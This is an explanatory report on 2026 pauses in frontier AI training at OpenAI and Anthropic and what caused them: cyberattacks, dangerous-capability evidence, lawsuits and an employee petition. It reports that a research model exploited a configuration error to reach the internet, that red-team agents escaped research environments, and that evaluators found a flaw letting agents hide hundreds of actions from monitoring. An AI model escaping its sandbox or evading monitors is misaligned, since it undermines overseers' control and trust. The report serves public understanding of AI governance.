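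OpenAI announced its first pause on 18 August. It had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning* attributes the pause to the attack on Hugging Face and to early evidence that a new model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework. Training then resumed under tighter controls. OpenAI was also developing a monitoring system that would need 20% more computing power, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack*.

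OpenAI's next pause lasted 11 days (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). It ran from 20 September to 1 October and covered reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI paused because a research model had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. During the pause, OpenAI had other agents try to escape from its research environments. Some succeeded, and the company fixed the weaknesses they had found.

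The outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. Under any rule that relies on inspection, an inspector who reads only the company's own logs could therefore miss what a model is doing.

Anthropic's second interruption was a delay of at least six weeks. It moved the start of pretraining for its next leading model from November to January to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei denied that a security incident was the reason. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei might extend the delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory. Anthropic's shares rose about 9% on the day of the announcement, according to Gupta in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*,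 so investors evidently did not regard the delay as a serious setback.

There is no evidence that a compute cap, a purpose rule, a data rule or antitrust action caused any of these interruptions. The nearest thing to a rule was OpenAI's safety framework, which the company wrote and can change. Like an audit standard, it led to action before release when there was evidence of a dangerous ability. But it binds only OpenAI and did not require the company to give up the model.

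Legal risk may have had some influence. Florida had sued OpenAI in June, and both companies were reportedly preparing to go public that summer, but neither publicly gave liability as its reason. LASST filed its suit over the Hugging Face attack on 29 September, nine days into OpenAI's second pause, and the four nonprofits sued after that pause ended. European regulators were in talks with both companies by the end of August, but CNA does not report that they ordered a pause.

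Employees may have had more influence. More than 1,100 people at the leading companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", the petition asking the US government to help build a way to slow development, and Nolan reports that some in the industry credited the petition for the summer pauses. The break-ins are a simpler explanation. They also prompted the petition, and OpenAI and Anthropic both said they were responding to the break-ins.

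Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. OpenAI has a commercial reason to agree. It said its September pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and it did not know whether other companies were following comparable standards. But InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's proposal for shared limits leaves open who would enforce them and what governments would do.

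Neither company was trying to give up general AI. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Under the laws in force in December 2026, Anthropic would make that decision itself.
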